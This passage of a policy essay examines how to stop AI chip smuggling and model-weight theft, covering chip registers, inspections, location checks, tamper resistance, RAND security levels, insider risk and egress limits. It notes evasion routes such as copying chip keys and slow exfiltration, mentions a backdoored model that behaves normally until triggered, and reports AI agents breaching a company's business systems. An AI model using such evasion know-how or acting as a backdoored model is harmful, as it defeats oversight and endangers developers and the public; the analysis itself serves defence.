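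With such a register, someone would have had to explain the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed's sites, or invent buyers for them. Each invented buyer would have given investigators another company to visit.

A register only contains what people report. Smugglers have already copied serial numbers onto other equipment, and these copies would go undetected until someone inspected the machines. The register would also start with large gaps, because nobody knows where many existing chips are. Honest companies would have a modest amount of extra paperwork, and they might worry about a government database showing how much computing power each of them has. The register would inconvenience a small group only if the dealer selling it a server cared about obeying the law.

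### Inspections

An inspector can check whether the chips in a data centre match the records without testing all of them. Suppose a company claims to have 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 1,000. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip working, the chance that all 30 are there is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

The inspector therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing. If the company has sold only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the inspector would need to test about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent.

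This calculation assumes that the company can't prepare. If it knows that inspectors come every December, it can sell chips in January and borrow replacements in time for the next visit. If each month instead carries a 10 per cent chance of a surprise visit, the chance of at least one during the year is 72 per cent, and the company can never safely leave the racks empty. Laiba Rehman writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits alongside scheduled ones for this reason.

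In the Super Micro case, an unannounced visit might have caught people moving the serial-number stickers, but the inspectors would still have had to switch the machines on to recognise the dummies.

American officials usually need the host government's cooperation to inspect a building in a country such as Malaysia, and arranging it can give the company warning. Chip makers could partly avoid this problem by writing a right of entry into their sales contracts. But inspectors would still have no reason to visit a flat or a small office with one server unless somebody told them about it.

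### Informants and investigators

Large smuggling schemes involve many people who could report them. Someone has to repack the servers, change the labels, forge the documents and book the freight. For illustration, suppose that a reward gives each person who knows about a scheme a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If only three people know about the sale of a single server, the chance is about 6 per cent.

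The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would pay people who report chip smuggling. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already has a similar programme for financial fraud, which pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export. For the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025, the largest fine would be about $1 billion. A tenth of that would be $100 million, enough to persuade most warehouse workers or brokers to report the smuggling.

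An informant gets a share of a fine only if the government collects it, and a shell company may have no money to pay it. The government could solve this by paying informants a fixed sum from a fund. Informants in Southeast Asia or China might also need protection from their employers or the authorities. Rewards cost the government little if nobody comes forward, but if many people do, it will need staff to read the tips.

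The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have enough people to enforce chip export controls. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and it has to enforce controls on many goods besides chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled over two years. At $31,000 each, those chips would be worth about $7.2 billion a year, nearly 40 times the bureau's budget.

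Hiring more investigators has few technical risks, and most of the other measures depend on it. For example, contradictions in a chip register help only if someone follows them up. But recruiting and training investigators takes time, and they would still give small purchases low priority.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show that their chips haven't been diverted. The act is part of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text dated 8 December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was expected to pass the bill within days. The bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation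 to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chip-making equipment.

The deadlines below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June. Negotiators may have changed details since then.

| Time after enactment | If enacted on 31 December 2026 | What the commerce secretary does |
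|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Late July 2027 | Reports to Congress on which mechanisms to use |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Proposes regulations |
| 1 year | End of 2027 | Issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | End of 2028 | Reports on stronger mechanisms, then again in each of the next three years |
| Up to 4 years | End of 2030 | May require the stronger mechanisms from the first of these reports |

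The secretary could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections at the buyer's site, regular statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and electronic checks on the chips' location. The choice could vary by region and company. The secretary could therefore comply with the law by relying on inspections that smugglers can prepare for.

Successive versions of the bill have become weaker. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a House draft from July 2025, shows the main deadline changing from 180 days to one year, but still required mechanisms that verify location. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the final rule had to make companies report chips that failed verification. In the June version, the rule only "may include" this duty. That version also lets the secretary keep a register of chips but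 doesn't require one, and allows a waiver if the mechanisms put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

The law's tracking requirement doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. A smuggler who buys chips in Texas and exports them labeled as "adapter modules" won't add a tracking mechanism first. The law would help catch that smuggler only if manufacturers built the mechanism into every chip, which they might do to avoid making two versions.

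### Checking a chip's location

The electronic check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The chip can't be further away than

d = v × t / 2

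where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply in 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use the larger figure, because a smuggler might have a radio link that is faster than fibre.

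Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away. A signal travelling at the speed of light would take about 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or anywhere further north. The same reply to a landmark in Bangkok wouldn't rule out China, because Yunnan is only about 830 km away. The chip would have to reply within about 5 milliseconds, so landmarks near a border have to be close to the chips they check.

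A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Singapore by answering late. However, a chip in Singapore may look distant if the network is busy or its owner routes traffic through another country. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 4,500 km of the landmark, which includes Singapore and much of China. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby.

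Location checks would have been very effective against the dummy servers. Stickers and false papers wouldn't have helped the owner pass, because the servers had no working chips to sign a response. Within days, the owner would have had to explain why thousands of machines weren't responding, instead of having months to prepare for an inspection.

Chips can fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as being in storage, under repair or on a network deliberately kept off the internet. If the system covered five million chips and one in a thousand failed to respond for such reasons, there would be 5,000 failures to explain. Eight more from a stolen server would be hard to notice among them, but another 145,000 would stand out.

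A more serious weakness is that the landmark checks where the chip's secret key is, which may not be where the chip is. A smuggler who copied the key out of a chip could put it in a small device in Malaysia that replies to the landmark while the chip runs in China. Forwarding the landmark's messages to the chip in China wouldn't work, because the replies would arrive too late.

The check should be fairly cheap, since it needs only software, a key in each chip and a network of landmarks. The June version of the bill doesn't direct the secretary to require physical changes to chips for the check. Investigating failed checks would probably cost more than running the system.

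### Chips that need permission to run

A location check can show the authorities that a chip has gone missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Under periodic authorisation, a chip would run for a fixed time, perhaps three months, and then stop unless it received a new signed permit that worked only on that chip. The owner could get the permit by passing a location check or an inspection. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a separate bill to require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

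Requiring chips to have a valid permit to run is one of the few measures that could stop a small group from using a smuggled server, because nobody has to find the server. The group could still use it for up to three months, which is long enough for a hacking campaign, and could also rent chips that had valid permits. A state training a large model would be worse off, because its whole cluster would stop unless it could forge permits or remove the check.

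Periodic authorisation is also the riskiest of these measures for honest users. If the office that issues permits went offline for long enough, data centres in many countries would shut down. Anyone who stole the office's signing key could issue permits for any chip. Foreign governments would have to trust Washington not to withhold permits during a trade dispute. The June version of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct the secretary to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that may limit what a chip can do, so periodic authorisation would probably need another law.

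### Limits on linking chips

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results. To prevent unapproved training, a chip could have fast connections to a small approved group of other chips and a slow connection to everything else. This would not affect most small users.

Suppose each group of chips has to exchange 2,000 gigabytes with the other groups after every training step. Each exchange takes 5 seconds at 400 gigabytes per second. At 1 gigabyte per second it takes about 33 minutes, which is too slow for a training run with many thousands of steps.

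Developers can partly get round this by letting each group train alone for a while before combining the results. If the groups exchanged data once every 500 steps, the 33 minutes would add an average of about 4 seconds per step. Training this way may produce a somewhat worse model, but researchers keep improving the methods. The limit also wouldn't stop a state from running thousands of separate copies of a finished model, because those copies don't need fast connections to one another.

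Manufacturers would have to design the limit into future chips and sell different versions to customers who legitimately need large clusters. The limit would not affect a group with one server.

### Tamper resistance

All the chip-level measures fail if the owner can extract the secret key or switch off the feature. Manufacturers can make this harder by storing the key deep inside the chip, designing the chip to reject software they haven't signed, and adding sensors that erase the key if someone opens the package.

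How well this check works depends on whether a smuggler has to break each chip separately. If extracting one key cost $20,000, doing it for 145,000 chips would cost $2.9 billion, about two thirds of what the chips would cost at $31,000 each. But a single flaw in the software that every chip uses might let someone disable the check on all of them. AI models that are good at finding software flaws make such an attack more likely, and the owner of a smuggled chip can refuse the update that would fix the flaw.

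China has chip designers and well-equipped laboratories that could work for years on defeating a chip's built-in protection. A pariah state would have more difficulty, though it might buy the method. Most small groups couldn't open a modern chip without destroying it, but they could use a software method once somebody had published it. It therefore makes sense to treat the protection as a delay and to keep inspecting.

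### Objections from the industry and from buyers

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Nvidia had already announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. It is fair to call the requirements untested, since a system that smugglers are trying to fool is harder to build than a tool for willing customers, but "infeasible" is much harder to defend for a basic location check.

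Nvidia has also argued that building kill switches into chips would help hackers. This is a strong objection to periodic authorisation but a much weaker one to location checks, which only require a chip to respond to a query and don't let anyone turn it off.

Chip makers also worry about losing customers to foreign competitors that could advertise chips without American tracking. Beijing has encouraged such doubts and denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The waiver in the June version is meant to address foreign competition, but the secretary must show Congress that foreign chips are available in sufficient volume.

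Foreign buyers object more to the November rule. In *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026), a Thai industry source says licensing would make chips slower and more expensive to buy. Data centres would have to hire specialists to find out who owns each customer and whether it passes its computing power to anyone else. Some projects that depend on Chinese customers could face delays. The source also expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain business because the exclusion for American companies spares them much of this burden.

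Most of these costs fall on companies that have done nothing wrong. The customer checks are hard to avoid, because a data centre that doesn't know who is using its chips can't keep them from a sanctioned user. The advantage for American companies is easier to fix. Under the June version of the Chip Security Act, the secretary would recommend whether export rules could be looser for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms. If the rules were loosened, a Thai company that could prove where its chips were might buy them as easily as Amazon does. Buyers otherwise have little reason to want location checks, and this would give them one.

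### A large cluster and a single server

| Measure | A state assembling a large cluster | A small group seeking one server |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Useful, until the smuggling moves to other countries | Little effect on second-hand sales |
| Controls on remote access | Strong against renting enough for a frontier run | None below about 760 chips |
| Register of owners | Useful if someone checks the entries | Little effect |
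| Random inspections | Strong if inspectors test the machines | Almost none without a tip |
| Rewards for informants | Strong, because many people must know | Weak |
| More investigators | Strong, and necessary for the rest | Weak |
| Location checks | Strong until someone copies the keys | Likely to be lost among innocent failures |
| Periodic authorisation | Strong until someone breaks it | Possibly strong, after the first permit expires |
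| Limits on linking chips | Moderate, and weaker as training methods improve | None |

The measures work better together against a large cluster. A smuggler who fools a licensing officer still has to explain why the chips don't respond to the landmark server that checks their location, and has to keep dozens of people quiet. BIS could start with investigators, informants and surprise inspections, which don't require new chips. Location checks could follow within a year or so if the secretary chose them and acted before the deadlines.

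These measures would not recover the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken into China. Those chips are becoming less useful for frontier training, though. If the computation needed to train a frontier model keeps growing fivefold a year, a cluster that was just large enough in 2025 will provide a twenty-fifth of what is needed in 2027. But the chips can run downloaded or stolen models for as long as they work, and even a few old ones are enough for a small group.

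## How can model weights be stolen, and which measures would prevent it?

A group with one server still needs a model to run on it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, so a group that wants the newest abilities without safeguards needs stolen weights. A frontier model's weights take up a few terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The owner can't keep them offline, because the servers that run the model for customers need copies.

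### Ways in

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They found real cases of the vast majority of these attacks, though mostly against other kinds of target.

Outside intruders often start with a software flaw or an employee's login details, and the machine they attack may be far from any data centre. The intruders who breached LastPass, a password storage company, began with an employee's personal computer. It was running media software with a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed more than two years earlier. Flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, called zero-days, are harder to defend against. A criminal group may find or buy one, but only strong states are likely to have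 many ready to use.

Insiders already have access to model weights or can ask for it. Someone may bribe or blackmail them, or a foreign government may get its own candidate hired. Others need no outside pressure to steal the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some people in AI companies believe everyone should have access to the technology, and that others think AI systems themselves should be free. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about a lot else.

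A laboratory also depends on cloud companies, equipment makers, contractors and outside software developers. An attacker who gets into one of these suppliers may be able to enter the laboratory too. Finally, someone could get physical access to the machines by slipping past the guards or, in the extreme case, by sending soldiers.

Each of these needs its own defences, since good software won't stop an employee from accepting a bribe. One forgotten copy of the weights can also make the other defences useless. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

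### Five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill and defines a level of security for each. A laboratory at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password, regular software updates |
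| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, better encryption, outside reviews of security |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Far fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the weights are in use, four layers |
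| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, very few outside suppliers, eight layers |

The same government can belong to either of the top two classes, depending on how badly it wants something. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than a hundred operations a year that level 4 should stop, but only a handful that would require level 5 to stop.

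Adding layers of security helps because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose each layer stops 80 per cent of attacks, and getting through one doesn't help with the next. Two layers let through 4 per cent of attacks, four let through 0.16 per cent, and eight let through about 1 in 390,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the attacker finds a way round every layer, such as a poorly protected copy of the weights. With four layers, the attacker's total chance of success is then about 1.2 per cent, and adding four more only cuts it to about 1 per cent. The company should then spend its money on finding poorly protected copies instead of adding layers.

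RAND offers the levels as a rough guide. Its experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, but some thought level 3 was enough to stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a great power. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

### Where the laboratories stand

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it protects the weights of its most capable models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded from this claim state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defined these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

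The exception for insiders is large because it covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It widened the exception in the same month that it first applied this standard of protection to a model.

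*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, says Anthropic repeated in August that it couldn't stop such insiders or the most capable state hackers, and added that no other frontier developer could either. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the frontier companies at roughly RAND's level 3. That may be slightly too high for Anthropic, since RAND designed level 3 to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. A gang should face serious obstacles if it attacks the company over the internet, but it might avoid them by recruiting the right employee.

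### What thieves have taken so far

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone breaking into a laboratory and stealing a frontier model's weights. The cases that people sometimes call AI theft involve leaked releases, stolen secrets or unauthorised use.

The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance, and said an employee of an early customer was responsible. RAND counts these as one clear and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. In both, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so better security at its own data centres wouldn't have prevented the leak.

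In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions another case, in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology.

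Secrets like these are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. But they are of little use to a terrorist group, which couldn't afford to train a frontier model even if it knew how. A rival power with its own data centres would benefit much more.

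Two leading laboratories had security incidents in October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents took under 12 hours to break into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights or source code. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

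Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights because the owner can end it. In April 2026, contractors at companies that labelled data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview. The key worked for about two weeks, but nobody got the weights, and Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

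Distillation doesn't involve the weights either, so securing them doesn't prevent it, although RAND includes it in its list of 38 attacks. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had distilled American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic expects weight theft to become more tempting as companies get better at blocking distillation and checking their customers.

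The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that states haven't stolen model weights. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of confirmed thefts is stronger evidence about criminals and terrorists, who would probably try to sell a stolen frontier model, demand a ransom or use it in attacks, any of which could expose the theft.

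### Fewer people with access

The simplest defence against insiders is to have fewer of them. Suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If 30 people have access, the chance is about 1.5 per cent. It also becomes harder for an outsider to find a useful employee to hack or bribe.

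How many people should have access to the weights was one of the most disputed points among RAND's experts. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Part of the disagreement goes away if researchers can work with a model without being able to copy it. Most of them need to run experiments and see the results, and a carefully restricted program can let them do that while the weights stay where they are.

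Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. A thief then needs an accomplice, or just a colleague too busy to look closely. If colleagues approve one request in five without checking it properly, the second approval still removes 80 per cent of the risk, which is a lot for a measure that takes so little effort. Anthropic's published plans also include temporary access, a requirement that employees explain why they need it, and fake weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the fake files, so anyone who does reveals an attempted theft.

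Vetting staff is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues say that American laws against discrimination keep companies from checking applicants thoroughly. They want governments to relax those laws and to tell companies about former employees of other laboratories who turned out to be security risks. They also worry that officials in a rival country may pressure a researcher visiting family there to reveal secrets before letting them leave. But companies can't rely on vetting alone to stop someone who decides two years after being hired that the public deserves the model, because background checks are better at finding debts and foreign contacts than at predicting such a decision.

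### Keeping the weights encrypted

Companies commonly encrypt files in storage and in transit between machines. But a chip running a model has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read the weights from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The weights arrive at the machine encrypted, and a separate server holds the key. The chip sends that server a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running. If the chip is genuine and the software is on an approved list, the server releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Someone who copies the storage drives or hacks the operating system gets only encrypted data.

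RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for large-scale use. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 chips already have the basic features. But if the approved software has a flaw that lets it send out the weights, the chip will decrypt them for the attacker too. A well-equipped state might also be able to extract the key from the chip, which is why RAND's higher security levels combine encryption with guards and inspections.

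### Slowing the way out

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out of the building, and their size helps the defender. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time it takes to send it is

time = size / speed

Transferring 1 terabyte of model weights would take about 2.2 hours over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

The delay gives the security team time to notice the theft. If its monitoring has a 5 per cent chance per day of detecting the transfer, the chance of detection is about 0.5 per cent for a transfer that takes 2.2 hours and more than 99 per cent for one that takes 93 days. But the limit has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. A thief who could use ten at once, each at 1 megabit per second, would finish in just over nine days and have a 62 per cent chance of escaping notice.

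When Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, it called them preliminary. It hopes eventually to set them so low that even someone who had thoroughly penetrated its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. The work has also helped the company by making it find out what data was leaving its network and why.

Some of RAND's experts thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and seriously disrupt normal work. The main difficulty is that an AI company legitimately sends out a lot of data. Suppose its models write 100 billion tokens a day for customers, at about 4 bytes each. That is 400 gigabytes a day, or about 37 megabits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second on all outgoing data would shut the service down. The company can exempt its answers to customers, but then it has to make sure nobody hides stolen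 data in them.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company has built a prototype that checks whether its service's answers came from a particular set of weights. This could help prevent theft, because an answer that someone had altered to carry other data should fail the check.

Limits on network transfers don't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a drive, so RAND's security level 4 bans personal devices near the machines that store them. Thieves may also be able to shorten a network transfer by storing each weight in fewer bits.

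### Should laboratories try to stop superpowers?

Hendrycks and colleagues think laboratories should aim to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders rather than the most capable states. They argue that protection against a superpower would take years of extreme effort and do great damage. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a public leak may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use a model to make a biological weapon.

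They are probably right about the next year or two. RAND's view that level 5 was out of reach supports them, as does Anthropic's experience. In May 2026, the company said it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October, it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security measures would slow people down. It hadn't put comparable work into physical security, but it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

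Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep AI from small pariah states, but the security they recommend is meant to stop terrorists and insiders, and a pariah state can be a much stronger attacker than either. RAND cites one estimate that puts North Korea's spending on cyber operations at $400 million to $800 million, more than any criminal gang could spend. Keeping weights from North Korea may require security close to level 4, even if nobody tries to keep them from China.

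Stopping criminals also requires increasingly strong security. Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, and the models that criminals can download are improving quickly. RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do in 2024. A gang that can find its own zero-days with an AI model may soon have some of the abilities that RAND attributed only to states, so a laboratory that stays at level 3 will gradually become less secure against the same people.

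### Copies in other countries

When a superpower steals a model, terrorists become more likely to get it too. The state has no interest in giving it to them, but its copy can also be stolen. The argument for tolerating theft by superpowers assumes that they would keep the model to themselves. Suppose every government or company that holds a copy has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of losing it to somebody else. With one holder, the chance of a leak in a given year is 5 per cent. If three states steal copies, it rises to about 19 per cent. The developer can do nothing about those states' security, and may not know that they have copies.

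Even intelligence agencies lose control of their secret tools. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. About a month later, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that, according to RAND, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The US government blamed North Korea, which would mean that a secret American weapon had reached a pariah state without the US intending it.

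Model weights would be harder to lose than hacking tools because the files are much larger, and an agency holding them could limit outgoing data as a laboratory can. But a state that stole a model to use it would probably share it with its military, universities or AI companies, and each would need a copy.

### Would better security undermine MAIM?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works only if rivals can see a dangerous project and disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies takes only a zero-day in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. They also give the risk of escalation as a reason not to pursue superpower-proof security. A government that could no longer see inside a rival's laboratory might assume that a dangerous project was under way there.

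In principle, the two goals are compatible. RAND found eight kinds of attack that are feasible for states but probably not for anyone weaker, so a laboratory could block all other attacks and remain vulnerable to a great power. But North Korea's intelligence services might also be able to use an opening left for China's, and AI tools may soon let a criminal group use it too.

For MAIM to work, a rival needs to know roughly what a project is doing and be able to stop it, but it doesn't need a copy of the model. A better solution is therefore for a company to protect its weights very strongly while leaving its data centre visible to satellites and its power supply and cooling exposed. The company could also accept inspections, from which a rival would learn more about the developer's plans than from a stolen file.

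Protection against theft can't be fully separated from protection against sabotage, because an isolated network that stops thieves also stops spies from reading researchers' messages and saboteurs from quietly spoiling a training run. Rivals could still attack the power supply or bomb the site, but these more visible options are also more likely to start a war. Very strong security could therefore make MAIM more dangerous without making sabotage impossible, unless states agreed on inspections first.

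This reason for leaving laboratories exposed is weaker than it may seem, because there is little evidence that states now deter one another in this way. A laboratory that stays exposed to support MAIM accepts a real risk of theft now in return for a form of deterrence that may never develop.

### The case for aiming higher

The strongest reason to aim for level 4 or 5 is that a rival power could do much more with a stolen frontier model than a terrorist group could. The rival has the chips to run thousands of copies and the researchers to improve the model. If the model could automate AI research, the rival might catch up with the developer almost immediately. Each side would then have less reason to slow down for safety, because the other could steal its lead at any time.

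An intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to change them. A state could train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal, then give false answers or damage its owner's systems. If governments and companies rely on that model, such sabotage might be worse than theft. Many measures against theft would also help prevent it.

RAND's level 5 measures would place a heavy burden on companies. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights would stay on a network with no outside connection. Staff would enter only under supervision and could take hardly any data out. Nearly all hardware and software would have to come from inside the company or from exceptionally reliable suppliers. When something broke, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to find the fault, even if customers were waiting. Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet, and RAND expects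 companies to need help from national security agencies.

A company wouldn't have to accept this burden for every model. Open-weight models catch up with most abilities within a year, so there is little point in protecting a two-year-old model against theft by China. It makes more sense to protect the newest models, especially unreleased ones. These are the most valuable to a thief and the easiest to isolate, because no customers need access to them. Once a company starts selling access to a model, it has to spread copies across many data centres, and level 3 or 4 may be the best it can do.

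Competition discourages companies from doing even this much. A laboratory whose security measures slow its researchers down may fall behind its rivals, while other people would bear most of the harm from a stolen model. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and concludes that a working system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to require companies to let professional testers try to break in. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for American law that classes stealing a covered model's weights, or maliciously changing them, as a "critical safety incident".

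Rules would take time to pass, and putting the security in place takes longer. Anthropic has set July 2027 as its target for a broad set of improvements to protect its weights and training systems, and it expects to complete a "strong majority" of them. But it thinks its models could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

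## Would rival powers cooperate to keep AI from rogue actors?

An American lab can guard only its own model weights. A group that fails to steal them can download a Chinese model with similar abilities some months later, and a pariah state that can't buy chips from American suppliers may find some on the Chinese resale market. Keeping AI from rogue actors therefore requires China's help, but the United States and China are each trying to get ahead of the other.

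Hendrycks and colleagues think rival powers could cooperate to keep AI from rogue actors because they share an interest in doing so. Every country benefits from limiting what terrorists can do, just as every country benefited from controls on uranium. A group with a good hacking tool could attack Shanghai as easily as Chicago, and an epidemic would spread across borders. They still list coordinating nonproliferation among countries as one of AI's "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution.

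### Nuclear precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union built much of the nuclear nonproliferation system together while aiming missiles at each other. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now, partly because the United States promised to defend allies such as Germany and Japan. The treaty failed to stop North Korea, which joined, cheated and then withdrew in 2003.

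Nuclear inspections work because a bomb needs material that is scarce and hard to make. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has used 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its threshold, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. Inspectors can count chips too, but they can't count copies of a model file, and the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 about five months later with perhaps one eleventh of the training computation. An equivalent drop for uranium would cut the amount needed for a bomb from 25 kg to 2.3 kg in the same five months.

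The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, agreed on a list of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. It made nuclear programmes slower and more expensive, though A.Q. Khan's network evaded it by having centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which wasn't a member. Advanced chips, like nuclear goods, have very few suppliers, so the group is probably the closest precedent for controlling them. However, the Soviet Union helped write the group's rules and was not their target.

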